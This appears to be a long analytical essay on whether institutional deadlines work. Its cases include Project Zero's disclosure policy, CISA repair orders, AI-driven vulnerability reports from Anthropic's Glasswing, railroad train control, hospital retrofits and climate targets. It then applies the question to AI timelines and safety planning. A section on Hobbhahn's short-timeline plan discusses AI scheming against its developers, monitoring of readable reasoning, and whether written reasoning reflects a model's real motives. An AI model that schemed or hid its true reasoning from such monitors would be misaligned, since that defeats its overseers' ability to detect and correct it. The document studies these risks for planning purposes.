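Quantum factoring records are a poor warning sign because a quantum computer has to correct its own errors on a large scale before it can factor any number of interesting size. The record could therefore stay unimpressive until shortly before the machine can break real keys. Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus made the sceptical case in a 2025 paper, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*. They argued that published demonstrations of quantum factoring had used numbers chosen to be easy, and they matched the results with the equipment in the title. Their criticism of the demonstrations is fair, but Gidney's estimates do not rest on them.

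A better objection is that the money might be more useful elsewhere. According to IBM figures cited in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), most data breaches result from human error. A small firm that spends its security budget on quantum-safe encryption while its staff reuse passwords has probably made a mistake. In December, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, said organizations with sensitive data or critical systems should speed up, but told most others to improve their overall resilience and take a measured approach to migration. Much of the more alarming advice comes from companies that sell certificates, key storage or consulting, as it did before 2000.

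Quiggin's remedy for Y2K, fix on failure, works badly here. An organization cannot take back a recorded conversation after someone learns to decrypt it. Devices also use digital signatures to check that a software update is genuine, so once attackers can forge those signatures, the owner can no longer trust the update that was supposed to repair the device. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* notes more generally that people can remove malware or patch a bug once they find it, while a replacement for broken cryptography generally takes years to develop.

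The complaint that the dates are unrealistic has more support, at least for signatures and equipment. Encryption Consulting notes that organizations often take years to replace embedded systems and the hardware that stores keys, so a 2030 date limits what they can sensibly buy now. A power company cannot copy the schedule of Anthropic and OpenAI, which expect to finish in months but are young companies with large engineering teams and little old equipment. Rushing is also risky, because a faulty installation of the new encryption might let in an ordinary attacker who has no quantum computer. This is another reason to use hybrids during the changeover, since the older method still protects the connection if the new software has a bug.

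## How well deadlines chosen by institutions are kept

Most deadlines for replacing encryption are still in the future, so nobody knows whether organizations will meet them. Software companies, American railroads and Californian hospitals have had deadlines that already passed. Some met nearly all of theirs, and others were more than a decade late.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, most of it made by other companies. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore gives software makers a 90-day deadline. It reports each flaw to the maker privately and publishes the technical details if there is no fix by then.

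Project Zero gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, or 7 days if attackers were already using the flaw. From 2021 until November 2026, a company that released a fix in time got another 30 days of secrecy so that users could install it. In an example from the *90+30 policy*, a company fixes a flaw on day 47 and Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. A company that missed day 90 could ask for a 14-day grace period if it could release the fix by day 104.

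Nobody knows when an attacker will find a given flaw, so Project Zero sets its own deadline for a fix, with publication of the unfixed flaw as the penalty. This resembles the milder version of Barrett's Doomsday Machine. Of 1,927 flaws subject to the deadline between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 85 percent within 90 days and another 12 percent in the grace period. Project Zero published the other 3 percent, 60 flaws, without a fix. It granted extensions longer than the grace period in only ten cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

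Google (2015) earlier reported that companies had fixed 95 percent of recent flaws on time, but that figure is less reliable. It counted only flaws that Project Zero had filed since October 1, 2014, and that companies had fixed by mid-February 2015. Only flaws filed in the first six weeks or so could have missed their deadlines by then, and the figure left out any of those that were still unfixed.

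Whether the deadline made companies faster is harder to establish. Schoen (2022) reported that the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, but warned that the samples were small and that researchers may have picked different targets. Project Zero also found that one company responded 40 percent faster over seven years of reports about the same product, which at least holds the target constant. But it acknowledged that some companies prioritized its reports and delayed those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other repairs.

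Much of the delay was in releasing fixes that were already written. Programmers working on WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, published a fix after 12 days on average, and Apple took another 61 days to release it. For Google's Chrome, publishing a fix took 5 days on average and releasing it took another 25. Microsoft, which mostly releases security updates once a month, needed the grace period for 19 percent of its flaws.

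Project Zero has also been slow to tighten its own deadline. In 2020 it tried publishing every flaw on day 90, even if a fix had come earlier, hoping companies would finish sooner to give users more time to install the fix. Willis (2021) reported no significant change and announced the extra 30 days, along with a plan to shorten both periods gradually, probably starting with 84 and 28 days in 2022. The deadline stayed at 90 days for more than four years after that. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also publicly name the company and product within about a week of each report.

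With AI, attackers can find flaws faster and can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for an extra 30 days is now pointless. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) therefore announced that Project Zero would again publish every flaw after 90 days, fixed or not, and would drop the grace period. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero is shortening the limit gradually partly because companies warned that some of them might stop trying if they had no chance of meeting the deadline.

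### Repair orders for flaws under attack

When a company releases a fix, the owners of affected computers still have to install it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal agencies must fix each one by the date the catalog gives. According to Bitsight (2024), a company that rates organizations' security, attackers use less than 4 percent of all known flaws, so the catalog also shows owners which flaws to fix first.

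Bitsight examined 1.4 million organizations and found that they took just under 175 days on average to repair a flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws and 621 days to repair one outside it, according to The Register. Federal agencies typically have only 21 days to repair a listed flaw. The comparison is weak evidence of the deadlines' effect, because they do not bind private organizations and because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, which is a good reason to repair them quickly anyway. The Record reported that organizations also repaired listed flaws 2.5 times faster when criminals were using them for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fear of an attack probably explains much of that difference.

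Comparing agencies with other organizations is more informative, because both have the same flaws but only the agencies are ordered to fix them. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports Bitsight's finding that federal agencies fixed flaws in the catalog 65 percent faster than other sectors. The orders may explain the difference, but agencies might be faster at fixing all flaws. Researchers could test this by checking whether the agencies' lead is smaller for flaws outside the catalog.

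Organizations repaired only about 40 percent of listed flaws by the deadline, compared with Project Zero's 97 percent. Project Zero's figure measures whether a company wrote a fix in time, which it has to do only once. The 40 percent figure measures a task much more like Y2K, in which thousands of owners each have to find and update their affected computers.

According to the security company Tenable, in June 2026 CISA replaced the single deadline for all exploited flaws with several based on risk factors such as how exposed a system is and whether attackers can automate the attack. This helps an agency with too few technicians decide which repairs to postpone.

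### More flaws than people can fix

A deadline makes people put one task ahead of others, which helps little when they have more urgent tasks than they can do. Open-source software, which has publicly readable code and is often maintained by volunteers, reached that point in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. By November 2, the project had 37,966 findings and had reported 5,087 of them to open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic (2026).

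Few of the flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing have a confirmed fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 were with maintainers. The repair rate is therefore about 4 percent.

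The count from VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, is probably too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws as patched because it includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. The dashboard showed 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By this measure, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months, so repairs had not stalled.

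*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in May. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws left unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Some of these reports describe nothing that needs fixing, but someone still has to read them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic also acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had far more candidate vulnerabilities than its staff could check.

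Suppose a project receives 20 genuine reports of flaws a week and can repair five, in the order they arrive. A report that arrives after four weeks has 60 others ahead of it and waits 12 weeks. Reports that arrive after about the first month will miss a 90-day deadline, and those that arrive after about the first ten days will miss a 30-day one. With either deadline, the project repairs five flaws a week in order of arrival, unless the deadline brings in more people or leads the project to repair the worst flaws first.

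Anthropic did not fully enforce its own 90-day disclosure deadline. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, and gives their maintainers 30 more days. For reports made from January 2027, the company is cutting the limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because someone else's AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. That is a good reason to hurry, but a shorter deadline does not give volunteer maintainers more time to work. Anthropic also promises to include a patch where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports, which seems more likely to help.

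Publishing flaws that were not fixed by the deadline was also safer when there were few of them. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws would not help attackers much, because they had plenty of others to choose from and still had to turn each one into a working attack. That argument is weaker when thousands of flaws are unfixed and AI can write the attacks.

Companies with paid staff have coped better. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

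### Automatic braking on American railroads

In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system brakes a train automatically if its driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

Most railroads were far from ready by then. They had to fit equipment to locomotives and along the track, obtain radio frequencies, and make every system work with other companies' trains. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some hazardous chemicals in January 2016 unless Congress extended the deadline. In October 2015 Congress extended it to the end of 2018. The New York Times (2015) reported that a clause in a transport law that December could in effect extend the deadline to the end of 2020.

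During the delay, in December 2017, a passenger train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three people. Investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the crash.

The second extension had stricter conditions than the first. According to the US Department of Transportation, a railroad could use the last two years only for certain work that did not involve hardware. Metro Magazine reported that Boston's commuter railroad, for example, had to finish installing its trackside equipment, including 194 interface units, before it could apply. This made the 2018 date a real deadline for installing hardware, the part of the work that inspectors could most easily see.

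It was not obvious beforehand that railroads would install positive train control (PTC) in time. In September 2018, GAO found that only one passenger railroad had applied for an extension and that it was unclear how regulators would punish the others. By the end of the year, four railroads had reported finishing and the rest had applied for more time, which Mass Transit's *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline* counted as meeting the deadline. Early in 2020, regulators still considered eight railroads at risk of missing the final deadline. On December 29, 2020, two days before that deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of track where the law required it.

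### Earthquake retrofits in California

California passed its law on hospital buildings in 1994, the year of the Northridge earthquake. Hospitals had until 2008 to make sure their buildings would stay standing in a strong earthquake, and until 2030 to make sure they could keep treating patients afterwards.

The state extended the first deadline repeatedly. Many hospitals had until 2013, and CalChamber's *Seismic Standards for California’s Hospitals* describes two changes that allowed more time. From 2007, the state could use a new risk assessment method to reclassify some buildings as safer, which gave them until 2030. A 2011 law allowed up to seven more years for hospitals that met planning and reporting requirements. According to *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, from the state's health department (HCAI), a 2018 law then allowed extensions to July 2022 for retrofits and replacements and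 to January 2025 for rebuilding. The California Hospital Association, the industry's own lobby, reports in *California’s Hospital Seismic Standards* (2025) that all but a small handful of hospitals had met the standard by 2025.

California is now also extending the second deadline for some hospitals. Building Design+Construction's *Calif. governor signs limited extension to hospital seismic retrofit mandate* reported that 674 buildings in 251 hospitals did not yet comply when the state agreed to give small, rural or financially distressed hospitals up to three more years. The state's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI) wrote to about 130 hospitals that might qualify.

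| | Train control | Hospitals that stay standing | Hospitals that stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2008 | 1994 | 1994 |
| First deadline | End of 2015 | 2008 | 2030 |
| Latest extended deadline | End of 2020 | January 2025 | 2033 for some hospitals |
| Result | All required track | Nearly all hospitals by 2025 | 674 buildings still to do in 2024 |

The main reason for the delays is money. KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* cites a RAND study that put the average retrofit at more than $92 million per building. At that average, retrofitting all 674 buildings would cost about $62 billion. State grants for small and rural hospitals total $2 million or $3 million a year, plus a one-time $50 million, which would not pay for one average building.

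California also has a penalty it can hardly use. The California Legislature's *CA SB1432* summarizes the law as requiring owners to retrofit a building by the 2030 deadline, or else demolish it, replace it, or stop using it for acute care. Closing a town's only emergency department would immediately harm the patients the law is meant to protect from an earthquake. Owners know this and can reasonably expect an extension. Congress was in a similar position when railroads threatened to stop running trains.

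Neither history shows that the first dates were useless, since later dates might have led to the same postponements, only later. But California's hospitals also replace old buildings for other reasons, and without a similar state that had no such law for comparison, nobody can say how many buildings they would have made safe anyway.

### When a climate deadline passes

Some critics think artificial deadlines do harm even when people take them seriously, by causing panic at first and then fatalism or disbelief. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known version of this argument. In 2018 the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, projected that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Newspapers took the early end of that range and reported that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

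Asayama and colleagues expected three problems. Politicians facing a tight deadline might try to gain time by letting temperatures overshoot the target or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which would limit warming without cutting emissions. Talk of an emergency could also help justify authoritarian government. Finally, climate damage tends to grow gradually, so people might stop believing climate scientists when the deadline passed without a sudden disaster. They acknowledged that the deadline had added urgency, citing the youth climate movement, but thought it would mainly persuade people who were already worried.

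The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure whether trust fell after an earlier deadline. A deadline that could be examined passed soon afterwards. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy had written in *Nature* that the temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should follow now that the date had passed. When such a deadline is missed, the people who set it have to either declare the cause nearly lost or name another date.

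One reply is that the 1.5°C target never marked a point where harm would suddenly jump. Chatham House's *Global warming* argued in 2023 that limiting warming to 1.5°C was still physically possible, but that debating whether it was possible distracted from deciding which changes to make. Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's coauthors, is more critical of the target and told Grist that it had always been impossible or nearly so.

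The risk of disbelief applies mainly to dates presented as forecasts of disaster, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's countdown to April 2030. When nothing special happened on January 1, 2016, no one concluded that trains were safe, because Congress had never predicted that anything would happen that day.

Postponement is a problem for both kinds of date, as the railroads and hospitals showed. Asayama and colleagues also warned that a deadline narrows attention to a single number. Companies did something similar when they prioritized the flaws Project Zero reported over others.

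### What the kept deadlines had in common

The Project Zero and railroad deadlines applied to specific companies. Project Zero sends each report to one company, and regulators had a list of 40 railroads. The 2030 climate deadline applied to the world, so no government could miss it by itself.

Regulators could also check the result, certifying train control one railroad at a time. It was harder to tell whether a software flaw had been fixed, and Project Zero often had to write to companies several times to settle the question. Its new rule avoids these disputes because publication no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed.

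Project Zero was prepared to enforce its deadlines by publishing flaws, and it did so 60 times in ten years. It lost almost nothing by publishing, whereas California would have had to close hospitals to enforce its deadline. A smaller penalty that officials would use, such as a fine that grew every month, might have worked better, though it would also have taken money that hospitals needed for building.

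The people responsible also had the workers, money and time to do the work. Of the four conditions, this one has the best evidence, because it varied while the others stayed much the same. The same railroads were legally required to install the same system by 2015 and then by 2020, and met only the later deadline. Open-source volunteers and large companies both received reports from the same AI models, but the companies could assign staff to handle the reports.

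These conditions come from looking back at a handful of well-documented cases and have not been tested. All the kept deadlines were also for work that people knew how to do. Installing train control across a continent was difficult, but engineers could describe in 2008 what a finished system would look like.

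## Planning against forecasts when the date is unknown

A forecast is the obvious basis for an institution's deadline when a problem has no known date. Forecasts can help one planner decide what to do first, but they seem less likely to lead thousands of independent planners to the same date, because AI forecasters disagree by decades and some changed their estimates several times during 2026.

### Planning against a hazard rate

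Suppose a disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening each year. A three-year safety project finishes in time only if three years pass without the disaster. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A one-year project has an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project has about a 33 percent chance.

These odds affect the choice between quick, partial measures and slow, thorough ones. In a hypothetical example, an organization can spend one year on a measure that would work half the time, or three years on one that would work 90 percent of the time. It can also do the quick measure first and then the thorough one, finishing both after four years. The table shows the chance that each plan prevents the disaster.

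| Plan | Hazard rate 3% a year | 20% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick measure only | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| Thorough measure only | 82% | 46% | 19% |
| Quick, then thorough | 84% | 56% | 35% |

If the organization knew the disaster was exactly five years away, it would skip the quick measure as a waste of money and start on the thorough one. If the date is unknown and the hazard rate is 20 percent a year, the average wait is also five years, but doing the quick measure first raises the chance of success from 46 to 56 percent. An organization that can afford only one measure should choose the thorough one if the hazard rate is below about 25 percent a year, and the quick one if it is higher.

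As in the encryption example, a planner who treats the median date as the deadline, here about 3.1 years away, accepts roughly even odds of being late. The same planner would also reject a four-year project as pointless, although it has a 41 percent chance of finishing in time. Planning for an earlier date is safer but may not be feasible. To keep the chance of being late to 10 percent, the organization would have to finish in less than six months. If no useful measure is that quick, the organization can be that safe only by delaying the danger.

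### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) examined which work on threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects gains value if people wait, and which loses it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Somebody who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that it dealt with the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

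Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage depends on the one before it, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about serial depth, since examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

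Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while recruiting or finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and recruitment, and the decades after that mostly on direct research. But this advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers. Training a researcher for five years makes sense if 25 years are left, but if only two are left, the training won't finish in time to be useful.

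*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers what to do when nobody knows whether AI will arrive within 20 years or in the 50 years after that. It compares work aimed at each case. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives within 20 years, while many future people will be able to help prepare for a later arrival.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, so one more year of work matters less when others will do a lot. Added to a total of 100 researcher-years, it is worth ten times as much as when added to 1,000. The value of extra work on early AI, compared with late AI, is then

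(p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁),

where 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI. The probability of each is p, the relevance of today's work to it is n, and the total work it will eventually receive is r. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely as late AI, yet extra work on it was worth about three times as much.

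A second model in the same paper favors late AI. It assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially by attracting more work, so making a field 1 percent larger today also makes it 1 percent larger when the solution is due. Expected future work therefore no longer counts against late AI. However, a 1 percent boost takes more work in a larger field, and the median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work so far as early AI. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

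The estimates behind both models varied widely. With the lowest estimate for each ratio, the first model gives 0.12, and with the highest it gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of work were worth doing and that people might be neglecting early AI. One possible reason for the neglect is fear of embarrassment, because if AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will almost certainly appear to have wasted their time.

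The first model also assumes that a little extra work always helps a little. If a solution needs ten years of experiments, each building on the last, no number of researchers can finish it in two, and their effort to prepare for AI arriving that soon is wasted. This weakens the case for favoring the very earliest scenarios. The probabilities have also changed since 2015, and several forecasts now put most of the chance of AI arriving before 2035, inside Cotton-Barratt's early period. Planners can still apply the same reasoning to a choice between preparing for AI in 2027 and preparing for it in 2033.

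Slow research may keep some of its value even if time is short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people could give an unfinished research agenda to a future AI to continue. Without such agendas, people would depend more on the AI's judgment about what to study. This is a reasonable hope for some projects, but it requires an AI that does the research honestly, which is part of what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve.

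### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because they are about different events. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance by 2116 of full automation of labor, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

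That gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But the AI Impacts definition covers only whether the machines could be built. Much of the gap probably comes from how people imagine "every task" and "any occupation".

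Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes in wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the choices analysts then make in fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. If half the respondents were sure of 2030 and half of 2100, averaging their probabilities would give a 50 percent chance by any year in between, while averaging their dates would give 2065.

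Forecasts have also shifted a lot. The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, held a year before, and its date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, has questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) that list specific tests a system has to pass. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates there fell from about 50 years away to about five. In early 2026, they found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

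The heads of AI companies expect AGI sooner. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. One test he proposes is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors believe that AGI is close.

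The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its estimates repeatedly during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the year before. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident.

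Less than three months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November had been less than 4 percent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. "Superhuman" here means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Much of this revision rests on METR's estimate, which is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

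| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the forecaster |
| Hassabis, 2026, in Kanchwala | Human-level thinking across a broad range | 2028 to 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

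A speed-up of this kind is hard to forecast because each advance may help produce the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasting experts considered whether AI could soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. They gave this an 18 percent chance in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. The report calls the resulting "planning challenges" for policymakers extreme.

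Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked many shorter ones against 18 months of events. Most had predicted slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six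 and 18 months.

Even specialists' forecasts for the next few months became outdated quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best figure at the time of the forecast was about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured a new model at about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

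These mistakes do not show that every forecast should move earlier. Forecasters can learn from them, and Todd's forecasts improved once Todd assumed that the faster recent trend would continue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Those who underestimated AI's progress on difficult tests could still be right about when it will replace every worker, because that is a different achievement.

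### A plan for the early scenario

Planners can prepare for an early date even if they doubt the forecast. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organization Apollo Research argued in *What's the short timeline plan?* that AI able to replace a top researcher could plausibly exist by 2027. He thought even skeptics should give this a chance of more than 10 percent, which was enough to require a plan. He imagined an AI company offering to follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months, but nobody had a good enough plan ready. He therefore wanted AI companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out their secrets, so that governments and academics could criticize them.

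Hobbhahn's own plan assumes that alignment research will produce no breakthroughs and that no company will be willing to stop. Its main aim is to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. People could then use that AI to work out how to make its successors safe. The most urgent measures are to keep AI reasoning in words that people can read and to build automatic monitors that check this reasoning and the system's actions. The plan also calls for better tests, enough security to prevent theft of the model, and safeguards that would work even if the system were scheming. Hobbhahn compared the plan to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about seat belts or airbags.

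Some of these measures have to start well before they seem necessary. Hobbhahn noted that security for a company whose research is done by AI may take a few years to develop, so the company will have it in time only if it starts early. Ord's point about serial depth therefore applies even when the schedule is short.

One reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan relies almost entirely on companies and leaves out work that would make governments more likely to step in. Governments sometimes act suddenly, as the US did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so a plan for short timelines could aim for stronger government oversight and less racing between companies. Another reader thought Hobbhahn exaggerated in writing that leaving out any of the most urgent measures would very likely end in catastrophe, since readable reasoning with good monitoring might be enough for the first such AI. Hobbhahn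 accepted this criticism and explained that leaving out a measure would mean taking more risk than anyone should.

A third reader asked how anyone would know whether an AI's written reasoning states the real reasons for its actions. Hobbhahn replied that common sense was not enough and that researchers needed to test this properly. The most important part of an emergency plan therefore depended on unfinished research.

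Hobbhahn's scenario has become more likely since January 2025, when even a 10 percent chance of it would have been enough to justify a plan. Lifland and colleagues now consider something close to it the likely outcome. Anyone who had waited for agreement on the forecast would have lost almost two of the plan's three years.

### Whether a forecast can be a shared target

The disagreement looks larger still when the forecasts are converted into hazard rates. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, which implies a rate of about 3 percent a year between those dates. Lifland and colleagues gave the automation of white-collar work before 2028 a 35 to 65 percent chance, which implies roughly 30 to 60 percent a year. If these rates stayed constant, a three-year project would have a 92 percent chance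 of finishing before the survey's milestone arrived, but only a 6 to 32 percent chance of finishing before Lifland and colleagues' milestone. The milestones differ, since the survey's also covers manual work, but a planner's choice of forecast will still make a large difference to the plan.

The planner may not have to pick one forecast. In the example of the quick and thorough measures, doing the quick one first gave the best chance at all three hazard rates. People with different timelines could agree on that order without agreeing on a date, at least where the quick measure takes few resources. They would still disagree about choices such as whether to train new researchers or put everyone to work on today's models.

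Researchers can also agree that a danger is urgent while disagreeing about when it will arrive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. The sample is small, but a shared worry like this could support joint work even without a date to plan back from.

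Another reason a forecast makes a poor common deadline is that a company that wants to postpone expensive safety work can find a respectable forecast that allows it to. The companies that fixed Y2K had no such choice. A forecast can also change by a year or more from one quarter to the next, which may be longer than the project itself. Forecasters disagreed about quantum-safe encryption too, but governments set common deadlines for agencies and suppliers, using the forecasts to help justify the dates.

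Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare for it because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which observations should make planners reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders might not find out when that happens. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems to themselves.

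## Calendar dates set for AI alignment and safety work

Governments and AI companies have set dates for safety work without waiting for forecasters to agree. Some people expect such dates to work because the world met the Y2K deadline, while others think AI is too different for the comparison to be useful.

### The comparison with Y2K

After governments' confused response to COVID-19 in early 2020, Y2K looked like a rare case of people dealing with a predictable danger in time. Thousands of organizations with no common authority had fixed the same technical fault, and people who compare AI to Y2K hope for a similar effort on AI.

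The pandemic also suggests why Y2K was easier. A computer's owner could set its clock forward to see what would happen without a repair, but in February 2020 politicians had no such way to see what April would be like. Most Y2K repairs were finished in about three years on ordinary budgets, while governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to impose restrictions and then had to maintain them. Alignment is closer to the pandemic in both respects, because its tests may be unreliable and developers have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

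In the personal blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) makes three further objections: Y2K had a date, while AI risk is always "five years away"; nobody wanted the Y2K bug, while millions of people want more powerful AI; and programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug.

The first objection is the weakest. The date for AI is less certain than it was for Y2K, but forecasts have not stayed five years away, as the large shift on Metaculus shows.

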